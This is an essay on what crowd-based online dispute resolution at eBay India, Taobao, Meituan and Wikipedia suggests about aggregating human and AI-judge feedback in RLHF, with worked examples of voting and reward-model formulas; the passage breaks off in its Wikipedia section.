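# What online dispute resolution shows about collecting human feedback on contested AI behavior

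## How crowds decide disputes and how AI developers collect judgments

Online dispute resolution means settling a dispute through an online procedure instead of in court or at a face-to-face meeting. It grew up with the online marketplaces of the late 1990s, where strangers in different countries had disputes over sums too small for a lawyer to take on. Sometimes the operator's staff or software settle the dispute, and sometimes the operator uses crowd adjudication, in which many non-professional users decide by vote or by discussion. Developers of artificial intelligence have a similar task. They train and steer their models with human judgments about which answers are good, and people disagree about that. Somebody then has to pick an aggregation rule, which turns many individual judgments into one decision or score.

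Marketplaces turned to online procedures because they had so many disputes. Colin Rule became eBay's first full-time employee for dispute resolution in 2003. In *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, Rule (2017) writes that only about 1% of purchases on eBay went wrong, but this amounted to more than 60 million disputes a year, averaging about $100 each. A thousand skilled mediators could not have handled them all. So eBay automated most of the work, with forms that led buyer and seller towards a settlement, and decided the remaining cases itself. Disputes over reputation were harder to automate because somebody had to judge whether a complaint was fair.

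### eBay India's Community Court

After a sale on eBay, the buyer could leave feedback, a public rating with a short comment, and bad feedback drove customers away. In 2008 eBay India opened a Community Court where sellers could appeal feedback they thought unfair. According to the trade press article *eBay India launch Community Court for feedback* (ChannelX, 2008), 21 randomly selected members would judge each appeal, 11 votes would remove the feedback, and there was no further appeal. Jurors needed six months' membership and a record of successful trades.

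*Crowdsourced Online Dispute Resolution*, a Leiden doctoral thesis (Dimov, 2017), gives the fullest account of eBay's procedure. The seller wrote a statement of up to 5,000 characters and could add three photos. The buyer had ten days to answer within the same limits, the seller had two days to reply, and the jury then had ten days to vote. Jurors were anonymous, and software excluded anyone who had traded with either side. If a juror often voted with the minority, or voted after barely looking at the evidence, eBay might send them an already decided case as a test. Jurors who failed the test received no more cases.

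eBay closed the court on 31 January 2012, explaining that single negative comments now counted for less in its evaluation of sellers. The closure is therefore no verdict on the jurors. Nor is there much to say about how often they were right, because Dimov assessed the procedure and left its outcomes aside. The idea lived on elsewhere: *Crowdsourcing Arbitration*, an article in the BCDR International Arbitration Review, treats eBay's court together with the juries of the Chinese marketplace Taobao and of Kleros as cases of one method.

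### From comparisons to a score

A large language model first learns to predict text from a large amount of human writing, so it reproduces the patterns in that writing, including harmful ones. The main remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce answers that people are predicted to prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps: raters rank possible answers, the developer combines their rankings if there are several, a reward model learns to score any answer, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

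Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat. One answer lays out the arguments and another takes a side. A rater, who may be a paid worker, a volunteer or an ordinary user, picks the better of the two. To get from many such picks to a score, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out as follows in slightly different notation:

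P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

Here x is the user's prompt, A and B are the two answers, r(x, A) is the reward model's score for answer A, and e is a constant, about 2.718. P is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers A. It depends only on the difference between the two scores. P is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when A leads by two. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If 60 raters in 100 prefer A, the best-fitting lead is about 0.41 points, whether the other 40 misread the answer or hold different values.

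Developers then train the language model to earn a high average score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. A setting that Halpern and colleagues write as β determines how much the score counts relative to the penalty. They warn that when β is large, small gaps in score can shift a great deal of probability. For the 60–40 split, if the original model gave each of the two answers half the time, then at β = 5 the fully trained model gives the majority's answer about 88% of the time.

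### Written principles and AI judges

Human raters are no longer the only source of comparisons. A program can often check answers in mathematics or code. *JudgmentBench* (2026) reports that where no such check exists, the two dominant training signals are rubrics, which list criteria for a good answer, and preferences between answers. An AI judge can apply a rubric far faster than people can.

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, distinguish constitutions, which hold general principles for all prompts, from rubrics, which are written for a particular prompt or field. In the simplest version of rubric scoring, a judge scores an answer on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of those scores. The weights can settle a disagreement without a vote. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.4 for caution, and another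 scores 0.6 and 0.8. The second answer wins 0.70 to 0.65 if the weights are equal, but the first wins 0.75 to 0.66 if completeness gets 70% of the weight. Shan and Shao also note that a rubric's phrasing and layout can change the judge's scores.

In January 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long document describing the values and behavior it wants from them. Claude uses the text to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic sought comments on the text from outside experts and from earlier Claude models. Human disagreement still enters when people decide what the document should contain and which principle gives way in a conflict, which is why Halpern and colleagues describe constitutions as raising the aggregation problem "one level up".

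### Questions of fact, rule and value

A crowd can be good at one kind of question and useless at another, so it helps to separate the questions in a dispute. For example, a buyer on eBay India might write that a parcel came late and badly packed. When it arrived and in what state are questions about what happened. Whether the comment meets eBay's conditions for removing feedback is a question of how a rule applies. Whether five days counts as late is a contested question, meaning that informed people may still disagree after seeing the same evidence, often because they hold different values. When members raised a similar question in eBay's forum thread *Community Court Changes* (2010), a staff member replied that eBay could not set the standard, because buyers differ in what they expect of delivery and packaging.

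For a question of fact, such as which day a parcel arrived, a good outcome is an accurate one. A jury that picks the wrong day has reached a bad outcome, even if it gave both sides a fair hearing.

Applying a rule requires consistency above all, so sellers in the same position should get the same answer. Courts achieve this partly through precedent. For a separate procedure covering feedback on car sales, Rule's team wanted to avoid the work of searching and debating old cases. It instead gave its professional evaluators four detailed written grounds, hoping these would produce the same consistency as precedent. The grounds included clear and convincing evidence that the comment was factually inaccurate, and an attempt by the writer to extract excessive value from the other party. Consistency alone is not enough, though, because a bad rule still gives bad results when applied consistently.

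When a dispute is over which value should prevail, there is no correct answer to check the decision against. We can only judge it by whether the procedure treated the sides fairly and whether the losers can accept the result.

The same division applies to AI feedback. When a frightened patient asks a chatbot about a diagnosis, raters may have to judge whether the survival figure in the answer is correct, whether the answer complies with the developer's policy on medical advice, and whether candor should come before comfort. Coyne's three models of the raters' role fit these questions fairly well. Raters can act as an extension of the designers, judging as the designers would, in which case the designers may overrule them at will. They can supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they can have authority as a representative group, whose decision binds the developer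 to some degree because of who they are.

Agreement among raters is a sensible quality check if they are all looking for the same fact. Coyne considers it inappropriate when they represent a divided population, because they should then be expected to disagree. eBay's monitoring of jurors who were often in the minority has the same weakness. It might catch careless jurors in a dispute about a delivery date, but in a dispute about reasonable packaging it could remove people with unusual standards. Coyne recommends splitting the rater's task into separate dimensions and designing the collection of judgments for each. That seems right, though people will sometimes disagree about which questions are factual and which depend on values.

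### What makes a procedure fair

Dimov distinguishes the fairness of an outcome from the fairness of the procedure that produced it, and lists fifteen criteria for procedural fairness. The first nine in the table below come from the European Union's 2013 directive on out-of-court consumer disputes. The other six come from psychological studies of what makes a procedure seem fair to people.

| Criterion | What it asks for | Did eBay's court meet it, according to Dimov? |
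|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Deciders with skill in resolving disputes and a general grasp of law | No |
| Independence | Deciders free of ties to the parties and of outside pressure | Yes |
| Impartiality | No prejudice for or against a party | Yes |
| Transparency | A process that people can understand and, if necessary, repeat | Yes |
| Fair hearing | Notice of the case and a chance to answer the other side | Yes |
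| Counterpoise | Measures against inequality in money and computer skills | No |
| Reasonable length | A result within 90 days, longer for very complex cases | Yes |
| Reasons | A statement of the grounds for the result | Yes in the summary, no in the discussion |
| Voluntary participation | Parties who take part by choice | Yes |
| Process control | Parties who shape the information before the deciders | Yes, with serious limits |
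| Decision control | Freedom to reject the result | No |
| Consistency | The same treatment across people and over time | No |
| Accuracy | A decision that rests on correct information | Yes |
| Correctability | An appeal or another way to correct a mistake | No |
| Ethicality | Conduct that fits people's moral standards | No objective assessment possible |

By this count, eBay's court met nine of the fifteen criteria. The entry on reasons is doubtful because, according to Dimov's own discussion, eBay did not ask jurors for reasons. Without that entry, the total is eight. Neither total should be read as a grade, because the criteria do not matter equally to the people involved. In research on disputes that Dimov reviews, Lind and Tyler (1988) found that control over the process and the decision mattered most to perceived fairness, followed by ethicality, and that the chance to correct a decision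 mattered least. People also value control over how their case is presented, even when they do not expect it to change the result.

Losers may accept a decision more readily if they think the procedure was fair. Dimov cites a 1984 study of small claims courts by McEwen and Maiman, in which disputants were more likely to comply with settlements they perceived as fair. The outcome could partly explain this association, since people who get what they wanted have reason to call the procedure fair.

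Two complaints on eBay India's forum show what can keep losers from accepting a verdict. In *EBAY COMMUNITY COURT IS CHEATING CUSTOMERS*, a buyer reports receiving an email that promised a verdict in ten days and, a few hours later, another saying that the feedback would be removed. The buyer concluded that no jury had ever voted. An innocent explanation is that the vote closed once eleven jurors agreed, but nobody seems to have told the buyer this. In *No use of Community Court at all. Ebay needs to recheck*, a seller who lost suspected that competitors had been on the jury and asked eBay's management to review the case. Both posts quote a notice of "a majority of 51% of the votes", but eleven votes of 21 make 52%, so the figure looks like stock wording. Two angry posts can't show how most losers felt, but they suggest why the criterion about reasons is there, since both losers came up with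 their own explanations when they were given none.

### When a majority is likely to be right

The classic argument for asking many people is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Take a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, and votes independently of the others. Then the majority of an odd-numbered group is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy climbs towards certainty as the group grows. For n voters the probability of a correct majority is the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of

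C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where k is the number of voters who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n.

If each voter is right 60% of the time (p = 0.6), a majority vote is right about 77% of the time with 13 voters, 83% with 21 (the size of eBay's jury), and 87% with 31. By the same theorem, enlarging the jury makes things worse if each voter is right only 40% of the time. The majority is then right in 23% of cases with 13 voters and 13% with 31. For a question of value, it is hard to say what p would refer to, and Coyne also reserves this kind of reasoning for objective facts.

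All this assumes that a simple majority decides. In December 2010, shortly before eBay relaunched the court as the Community Review Forum, sellers in the thread about the changes complained that the court's notices now required five votes out of seven. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a seller who deserved to win would have won 83% of the time under the old rule and 42% under the new one. An undeserving seller's chance of winning would also have fallen, from 17% to 10%. Juror accuracy is the same in both cases, so the shift in errors onto sellers comes from the smaller jury and higher threshold.

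Real crowds break the independence assumption more easily than any other. Suppose jurors are right 75% of the time in most disputes, but in 30% of disputes they share a bias, such as sellers siding with sellers, that cuts each juror's accuracy to 25%. The average juror is still right 60% of the time. Yet a majority vote of 13 such jurors gets only 69% of cases right, and a vote of 31 gets 70%. Adding more jurors can't raise the figure above 70%, because they all tend to go wrong on the same cases.

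Copying does similar damage. On iCourthouse, a website founded in 1999, anyone could post a verdict on a dispute, and every juror saw the earlier verdicts first. Dimov considers this a major drawback and points to what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an informational cascade, in which people stop relying on their own information and follow the signals of those before them. If three people in a group of 31 judge for themselves and the other 28 adopt the majority view of those three, the group is right 65% of the time, compared with 87% if all 31 judge for themselves. Letting jurors talk to each other does not reliably fix this. Dimov cites an experiment by Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (1999) in which deliberation made individual judgments more extreme and the juries no more predictable.

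Statisticians calculate how many independent votes a correlated group is worth as n / (1 + (n − 1) × φ), where n is the size of the group and φ is the average correlation between two members' errors. At a correlation of 0.1, 21 jurors are worth seven independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven model families, whose main task was to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72% of the items, practically the same as the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps, even with access to the correct answers.

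Kohli counted a model's answer as correct if it matched the majority label of 100 human annotators. A third of the items came from those on which the annotators were most divided, so an answer marked wrong on one of these items may have matched the label chosen by a sizeable minority.

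## Taobao's volunteer juries

Alibaba, which owns the Chinese marketplace Taobao, opened its Public Jury in 2012, the year eBay closed its court in India. By the end of 2018, about 1.7 million volunteers had cast more than 100 million votes on 16 million cases. In *You Be the Judge*, an excerpt from a book on Chinese e-commerce, Liu cites a former employee who designed the jury. Taobao's staff found many disputes hard to decide and thought it fairer to involve users, and according to the employee, this mattered more than the volume of disputes.

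Some cases concerned behavior that Taobao itself objected to, such as aggressive language in reviews. In others, a seller had refused a buyer's request for a refund. These refund disputes drew the most criticism, because a verdict for the buyer cost the seller money. *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, by Kwan, Yang and Zhang, analyzes all 618,329 refund disputes that the jury decided between June 2016 and February 2018. During that period, 155,520 jurors cast 6.2 million votes.

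### From complaint to verdict

When a seller refused a refund, the buyer could take the dispute to Taobao and choose whether customer service or the jury would decide it. Jurors had to have been registered users for over a year and have a good credit history on the platform, which made it harder to create accounts just to swing a vote. They also had to complete training and pass exams for each category of case.

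Taobao collected disputes until it had enough of one type, divided them at random into packs, and sent each pack to a random subset of jurors. Each juror got the cases in a different random order. A seller who had talked friends into becoming jurors therefore had little chance of having them judge his or her case. Jurors could skip a case, but Taobao's managers said this was rare, and they suspended the accounts of jurors who kept skipping.

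Jurors saw both sides' evidence with the names removed and voted anonymously. They could not contact each other or the parties, and they learned the result only when they next logged in. For each refund dispute they earned 10 experience points, whichever way they voted, and points raised their rank on a scale from 1 to 8. The points therefore gave them no reason to guess how others would vote, unlike eBay's system, which tested jurors who were often in the minority.

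The first side to reach a set number of votes won. That number was 16 in June and July 2016, 7 from August 2016 to December 2017, and 16 again in early 2018. The first side to reach seven would also have won a majority of 13 votes, but stopping early reduced the average to nine votes per case. Taobao then enforced the verdict, for example by taking money from the seller's deposit. The loser could appeal to customer service, but the records mark fewer than 100 cases as appealed. Losers may have accepted the verdicts or seen little point in appealing.

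The median case took 73 minutes from submission to verdict, compared with three to four days at customer service. The median was 40 minutes under the 7-vote rule and 22 hours under the 16-vote rule. Panel size explains only part of this difference, because in the 16-vote periods the median wait for a first vote was 13 hours, while the voting took about three hours.

### Buyers and sellers judging the same case

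Sellers complained that most jurors were buyers and would side with buyers. About 80% of the jurors were indeed buyers, and the median case gave the seller only a third of the votes. That alone proves nothing, since buyers may simply have had the better case more often. Kwan and colleagues therefore compared buyer and seller jurors who had voted on the same dispute. In simplified form, they estimated

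vote(i, j) = β × seller(j) + case(i) + controls + error

Here vote(i, j) is 100 if juror j sided with the seller in case i and 0 otherwise, and seller(j) is 1 if the juror was registered as a seller. The term case(i) accounts for whatever made the case strong or weak for all its jurors equally. The controls include age, gender, province and experience. β is then the in-group bias, the tendency to favor one's own side, in percentage points.

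Seller jurors were an estimated 4.07 percentage points more likely than buyer jurors to vote for the seller, with a 95% range of roughly 2 to 6 points. Since about 40% of all votes went to sellers, this is a relative difference of about 10%. Selective skipping does not seem to explain the gap. If seller jurors had chosen cases that sellers were winning, they would have cast a larger share of the later votes in those cases, but their share was about the same, 15% to 16%, whichever side led after the first five votes.

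The gap was larger in close cases. Kwan and colleagues judged closeness by the first three votes of each case and measured bias in the fourth to seventh, so that they didn't classify cases using the votes they wanted to explain. The gap was 3.3 points after a 3–0 start and about a third larger after a 2–1 start.

The in-group gap also grew when jurors saw their own side losing. When jurors returned to the site, they saw how the cases from their last active day had ended. Kwan and colleagues calculated how much more often the majority had ruled for the opposing side than the juror had. When this difference was 20 points higher, the in-group gap was about 6 points wider, among both buyers and sellers. Jurors seem to have favored their own side more instead of learning from the majority.

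### What experience did

Bias was much smaller among experienced jurors. The estimated gap between buyers and sellers with the same number of experience points was

gap = 23.4 − 1.86 × ln(points + 1)

The gap is 23 points among complete beginners. It falls by about 95%, to a little over one point, at 133,547 experience points, which Kwan and colleagues call the median level of experience. But this median is taken over votes rather than over jurors, and a few people cast most of the votes. A juror at that level had judged more than 10,000 cases. The median juror had about 141 experience points, and at that level the formula still gives a gap of 14 points.

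The top 1% of jurors, about 1,550 people, cast more than 70% of the votes, and the top 10% cast more than 90%. The median juror decided three refund disputes in the whole period. The low average bias therefore largely reflects the votes of a small group of very practiced volunteers.

It is less certain that practice made jurors fairer, because people with a grudge against sellers may just have left sooner. When Kwan and colleagues followed the same jurors over time, the gap shrank with experience, which suggests learning. In the 7-vote period, however, this result was statistically significant only among jurors who had been active on at least 25 days. When the researchers measured experience by the number of refund disputes judged, the decline within jurors was small and not significant in the full sample. Some learning is plausible, but a developer should not expect training to remove 95%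 of a rater's bias.

### From biased votes to changed verdicts

A small bias in jurors' votes affects the outcome much more in close cases than in clear ones. Suppose 13 jurors each have a 50% chance of siding with the seller, so the seller wins half the time. If each juror's chance rises by 4 points, to 54%, the seller wins about 62% of the time. In a clear case, where each juror has only a 20% chance of siding with the seller, the same 4-point shift raises the seller's chance of winning from 0.7% to 1.9%.

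To estimate the effect across all cases, Kwan and colleagues simulated 500 days of the jury with 1,000 disputes a day. Simulated jurors joined, gained experience and left at rates based on the data. The researchers could not tell from the data which side was biased, so they tried both extremes. They first treated buyers as neutral and replaced every vote with that of a buyer with the same experience. Under this assumption, seller bias changed 0.3% of outcomes. When they treated sellers as neutral and used seller votes instead, buyer bias changed 2.17% of outcomes, which the abstract gives as "no more than 2%". The figure for buyer bias is higher because buyers cast about 85% of the votes.

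Two percent is reassuring for the system as a whole, though in 618,329 disputes it would come to some 13,400 verdicts. It also depends on most disputes being fairly clear. In a version with more close cases, the upper figure rose to 3.1%. The simulations also covered changes to the procedure:

| Procedure | Outcomes changed if only sellers are biased | Outcomes changed if only buyers are biased | Votes per case |
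|---|---|---|---|
| First to 7 votes | 0.31% | 2.17% | 8.3 |
| First to 16 votes | 0.30% | 1.79% | 19.0 |
| Close cases go to experienced jurors | 0.09% | 1.28% | 8.3 |
| Close cases go to experienced jurors, clear ones to beginners | 0.11% | 1.31% | 8.4 |
| Beginners vote first, experienced jurors join in close cases | 0.34% | 3.35% | 8.4 |
| Twice as many new jurors | 0.36% | 2.54% | 8.4 |

More than doubling the number of votes reduced the effect by only 5% to 17%. Larger panels average out individual quirks, but they also bring in less experienced people. Experienced jurors voted first. Under the 7-vote rule, the first juror in a case had 242,515 points on average, and the thirteenth had 76,295. Recruiting more volunteers made the problem worse, because newcomers were very active for a short time, took seats from experienced jurors and then mostly left.

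Routing close cases to experienced jurors did better. If the first five votes split 3–2, which happened in about 18% of simulated cases, only jurors with more than 54,600 points could see the case after that. This cut the effect of bias by 41% or 71%, depending on which side was biased. In the second version, cases that began 5–0 went to beginners, who could practice where their bias did little harm. Both results assume that experienced jurors judge close cases better because the gap between buyers and sellers is smaller among them.

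### No correct verdicts to compare with

That assumption is hard to check, because the records don't show which verdicts were correct. Kwan and colleagues could measure in-group bias but not accuracy. If a doctored photo fools buyers and sellers on the jury equally, the in-group gap is zero but the verdict is still wrong. Part of the gap may even reflect knowledge rather than bias, since a seller may recognize a common refund trick and a buyer may recognize a misleading product photo. Kwan and colleagues suggest comparing the jury's decisions with those of customer service staff, which would at least provide a second opinion.

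The researchers used agreement with the other jurors as a rough substitute for accuracy. A juror's vote matched the majority of the others about 76% of the time, and this rate rose by about 8 percentage points between no experience and the median level. The researchers interpret the rise as better judging, but it could also come from jurors learning what usually wins or from dissenters leaving. Jurors whose votes had matched more outcomes in one quarter were more likely to take part in the next, although Taobao gave no points for agreement. As with eBay's tests of minority jurors, losing dissenters does the most harm on contested questions.

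Taobao put some contested questions to juries of 800 to 1,000 people. In one case Liu describes, the site carried baby bottles from a well-known Japanese brand, Doctor Betta, and from a Chinese imitator that had legally registered the name Betta. Keeping both would mislead parents, but removing a lawful brand might look unfair to sellers. The jurors voted to remove the imitator. Taobao learned from the vote which risk its users minded more, a question no evidence about the bottles could have settled.

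### Why the refund disputes left the jury

The refund jury ended even though the measured effect was small. In January 2018 the Alibaba unit that supplied these disputes reduced their number, partly because sellers complained about bias, and in February it withdrew them altogether. In those last two months, the estimated gap between buyer and seller jurors was indistinguishable from zero, apparently because the seller jurors who voted then were unusually experienced. Sellers had no way to see that; they could see only that most jurors were buyers, that the buyer had chosen the procedure, and that sellers won about 38% of the time.

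Panels with equal numbers of buyers and sellers would have addressed the complaint more visibly than a regression. But seller jurors cast only 15% of the votes, so Taobao would have had to recruit many more of them, and the new ones would have been beginners. Liu writes that Taobao's main site used the jury widely by 2020. That is consistent with the withdrawal only if the jury kept hearing other types of cases or started hearing refund disputes again.

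### Xianyu and Meituan today

Crowd adjudication has spread to other Chinese platforms. In 2017, Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for used goods, started a court in which 17 volunteers decide disputes between buyers and sellers. The food delivery company Meituan followed in 2020 with juries for reviews. Both were in use in September 2026, according to 凤凰周刊's *沉迷当‘互联网包拯’的年轻人，正通过在线评理弥补现实中的无力感* (2026), an article on young people who judge such cases as a pastime. A month earlier, 中新网's *电商平台大众评审机制兴起 “赛博判官”如何主持正义* (2026) reported that public juries were becoming more common on shopping platforms.

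Meituan's procedure resembles eBay India's. A restaurant appeals against a bad review, and jurors look at the review, the order and the restaurant's defense, then vote on whether the review appears on the restaurant's page. According to Sixth Tone's *Eat, Click, Judge*, an undated report from some years into the scheme, jurors need a verified account and a purchase in the past three months, and must complete a test with five mock cases. The majority decides the case if more than 11 people vote, and Meituan decides if there is a tie or too few people vote. Jurors may get coupons but no money.

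Many jurors take part for fun. In one case that 凤凰周刊 describes, a customer wrote that a milk tea was hot enough to kill, and the shop replied that the customer was clearly still alive to type. A juror told Sixth Tone that others seemed to vote on the parties' tone or for the funnier comment. Another said she often felt she was guessing the majority's opinion rather than using her own judgment. She also regretted that jurors had to choose one side when both had a point, and that they never heard from the couriers. Two jurors' impressions are weak evidence, but they suggest that people still think about how others vote when the tally is hidden.

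A court may also hold a platform to its users' verdict. Users of a trading site for commemorative coins voted 7–1 for the seller of a silver coin, but the site overruled them and granted the buyer a refund. According to DoNews' *平台擅自推翻评判官裁决被判违约* (2026), a machine-written news brief, the Beijing Internet Court ruled in September 2026 that the site had broken its own rules and ordered it to compensate the seller.

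### AI models that predict the verdict

Human juries can be slow, and in *CyberJurors*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could replace them. The researchers collected 6,000 disputes over used goods from an unnamed platform that, like Xianyu, uses panels of 17. The cases came from the histories of 14 volunteer jurors and included the chat logs, photos and videos that both sides had submitted. Sellers won 62.6% of the cases, a far higher share than on Taobao. Buyers of used goods have to expect some wear, and the rules that the researchers wrote for their simulated jurors allow refunds only for serious problems, so the higher share need not mean that the human jurors favored sellers.

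The best single model, Gemini 3 Pro, predicted the winner in 63.5% of the test cases, compared with 62.7% for always answering "seller". Most of the models leaned towards buyers. In cases that the human jury had decided by a single vote, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy differed by 66.5 percentage points depending on which side had won. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Sun and colleagues then built a simulated jury of 17, all running on one small model with different personas. Each juror identifies the point in dispute, picks out and inspects the relevant evidence, compares the two sides and votes. The jurors then read a summary of each other's reasons and may change their votes, for up to three rounds. They also receive guidelines that a model distilled from earlier verdicts. The simulated jury predicted 72.9% of verdicts. The 14 human volunteers had individually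 matched 80.3%, which is slightly inflated because their own votes counted towards the verdicts.

As at Taobao, the number of jurors mattered less than who judged and how they judged. Most of the improvement came before more jurors were added. On a separate set of cases, the small model alone scored 54.2%. Written rules raised this to 58.8%, and examining the evidence step by step raised it to 67.3%. Going from one juror to 17 who could discuss the case added less than 3 points, and guidelines from earlier verdicts added another 2 points. The full jury used about 17 times as much text as a single juror examining the evidence step by step.

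The simulated jurors also poorly predicted how divided human jurors were. They tended to vote heavily for one side, and their tallies differed from the real ones by an average of 4.7 votes out of 17. In cases that human juries had decided 11–6 for the buyer, the simulated jurors picked the buyer only 37% of the time before discussion and 46% after it, perhaps because their written rules favored sellers. Since they were scored on how well they matched human juries, a perfect score would mean reproducing those juries' mistakes too.

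### What a panel of raters could copy

Many of Taobao's rules could apply to people who rate AI answers. A developer can assign answers at random, hide other people's ratings until a rater has submitted their own, and pay raters the same whether or not they agree with each other. It can also have people from opposing camps rate the same answers and record which camp each rater belongs to. Kwan and colleagues could measure in-group bias only because jurors from both camps voted on the same Taobao cases. Panels of language models can also use random assignment and blind voting, but personas on a single model are a weak substitute for different people.

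Stopping once one side has seven votes saves work when the developer only needs a winner. For a reward model to learn how divided people are, the developer has to keep the tally and preferably collect all 13 votes, because stopping early gives more weight to the people who answer fastest.

Sending close cases to experienced raters makes sense when the question is whether an answer states a dosage correctly or breaks a written policy, because a 3–2 split then suggests that somebody has missed something. When the question is whether a chatbot should take a side on eating meat, the split may accurately reflect public opinion, and sending the case to experienced raters would replace it with the views of a few people who rate often. For such questions, a developer would do better to recruit more raters from each side and to avoid telling them how often their side has lost.

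## Open discussion on Wikipedia

Taobao's jurors voted without speaking to one another, whereas Wikipedia's volunteer editors settle disputes by arguing in public and can comment as often as they like. The editors need to reach some result because opponents have to share a single article on each topic in each language edition.

Many of these arguments concern the neutral point of view, one of Wikipedia's core policies. It requires editors to represent the significant views in reliable sources fairly and in proportion to their prominence. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) explains that under the policy, editors should describe a controversy without resolving it. These disputes are formally about how to apply a rule, but they often involve a contested question too, because informed editors can disagree about which sources are reliable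 and how much space a minority view deserves.

### From the talk page to the closer

Suppose one editor adds a paragraph about a scandal to a politician's article and another deletes it. They first discuss it on the article's talk page, which anyone can read. If they can't agree, either of them can open a request for comment by writing a neutral question and adding a tag. A bot then lists the request and notifies a random selection of volunteers. After 30 days the bot removes the tag, unless someone extends the discussion. If there is no consensus, the earlier text normally stays, so the side that prefers it only has to prevent agreement.

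An editor who took no part in the discussion, known as the closer, reads it and writes a statement of the result. Closers have far more discretion than Taobao, which decided results by counting votes. About half of all requests include a poll, but Wikipedia expects closers to weigh arguments by its policies, so three people who cite good sources can prevail over ten who just write "oppose".

Jane Im, Amy Zhang, Christopher Schilling and David Karger interviewed ten of the most frequent closers. *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion* (Zhang, 2019) gives the results in full. Six closers felt that a request for comment was not a vote, while two said that the majority still mattered. Seven said it was important to stay neutral, and some avoided subjects they had strong opinions about. Closers occasionally work together, and one recalled that a colleague had corrected a mistaken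 reading of the discussion.

### Requests that nobody closes

Im and colleagues collected 7,316 requests for comment from English Wikipedia, dating from 2011 to 2017, and could determine how 7,087 of them ended.

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An uninvolved editor formally closed the request | 4,086 | 57.65% |
| Someone ended it informally by removing the tag | 672 | 9.48% |
| It went stale | 2,329 | 32.86% |

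The study found that 42% of requests had no formal closure, while press accounts such as MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved* report that a third went unresolved. Both figures are right, because the 42% also includes requests that ended informally, often because people agreed or the requester withdrew. The one-third figure counts only stale requests, so it is the better measure of failure, though it may be slightly too high because people sometimes reach an obvious consensus and leave without removing the tag.

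To find out what goes wrong, the researchers also read 40 requests that nobody had formally closed. In 22 of them, participants had commented on the state of the discussion. In 14 of those, the trouble involved something the person who opened the request had done, such as asking a vague or slanted question or recruiting sympathetic editors. Four had turned into bickering.

Six of the ten closers also said they stayed away from discussions that were too complicated to make sense of, and six from subjects they knew too little about. Some expected the losers to follow them to their personal talk pages and dispute the result. One had closed a dispute between two large factions, and when that closer later applied for a role on the site, people held it against them. The work is unpaid, and a difficult case can take several hours. Of the 759 people who closed at least one request, 57% closed only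 one, while one account closed 352.

Im and colleagues then trained a program to predict whether a request would go stale, using 61 features such as the discussion's length, its tone and the participants' experience. With data from the whole discussion, the best version was right 75.3% of the time. Always predicting that a request would not go stale would have been right 67.2% of the time, so the program avoided about a quarter of the errors that approach would have made. One week into a discussion, the program's accuracy was around 70%, according to the researchers' summary in WikiConference North America's *Supporting deliberation and resolution on Wikipedia* (2019). MIT News gives 75% for the one-week prediction, but that seems to be the figure for complete discussions.

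Requests with experienced participants were more likely to end, and those with many comments or long chains of replies were less likely to, though the correlations were weak. This suggests that an editor who likes the existing text could win without persuading anyone, by arguing until no closer wants to read the thread. The study can't show whether this happens, because the program predicted only whether a request would end, not who would win.

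### How edit wars develop

In an edit war, editors keep undoing each other's changes. Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, measured these wars in the English edition up to January 2010. They looked for pairs of editors who had each reverted the other, meaning that each had restored an earlier version of the article over the other's change. Their measure of conflict is

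M = E × Σ min(Nᵢ, Nⱼ)

The sum runs over these pairs. Nᵢ and Nⱼ are the numbers of edits the two editors have made to the article, and E is the number of editors who have been in any such pair. Using the lower of the two numbers gives vandalism little weight, because vandals rarely make many edits before someone bans them. The formula also leaves out the pair with the highest value, so a feud between two people does not make an article count as controversial. Suppose four editors form three pairs, with lower edit counts of 150, 80 and 10. The formula drops the 150, so M = 4 × (80 + 10) = 360.

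Yasseri and colleagues called an article controversial if M exceeded 1,000. About 12,000 articles did, less than 1% of the 3.2 million in the English edition. M practically never falls, so a peaceful period appears as a flat stretch in its curve. Many controversial articles had one edit war followed by peace. A smaller number alternated between war and peace. In the rest, the edit wars never stopped. This last group included the most disputed articles, the fewer than 100 with M above a million.

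The researchers call the pattern with a single war "consensus", but the measure M stops rising whether the opponents have agreed or one side has given up.

A few editors did most of the fighting. In many articles, the five most combative pairs of editors accounted for more than half of M over long periods. Their share was lowest in the endless wars, where new editors kept replacing those who had left.

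Iñiguez, Török and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment*, built a simple model of this process. Each editor has an opinion x between 0 and 1, and the article has a position A on the same scale. An editor who finds the article too far from his or her opinion changes it according to

A → A + μ × (x − A)

where μ is the share of the distance covered by one edit. If the article is within the editor's tolerance, the editor's opinion moves towards the article instead. For example, let the article stand at 0.5, the editor at 0.9, μ at 0.5 and the tolerance at 0.15. Two edits in a row move the article to 0.7 and then 0.8, which satisfies the editor. Editors with similar opinions also talk to each other and move closer together.

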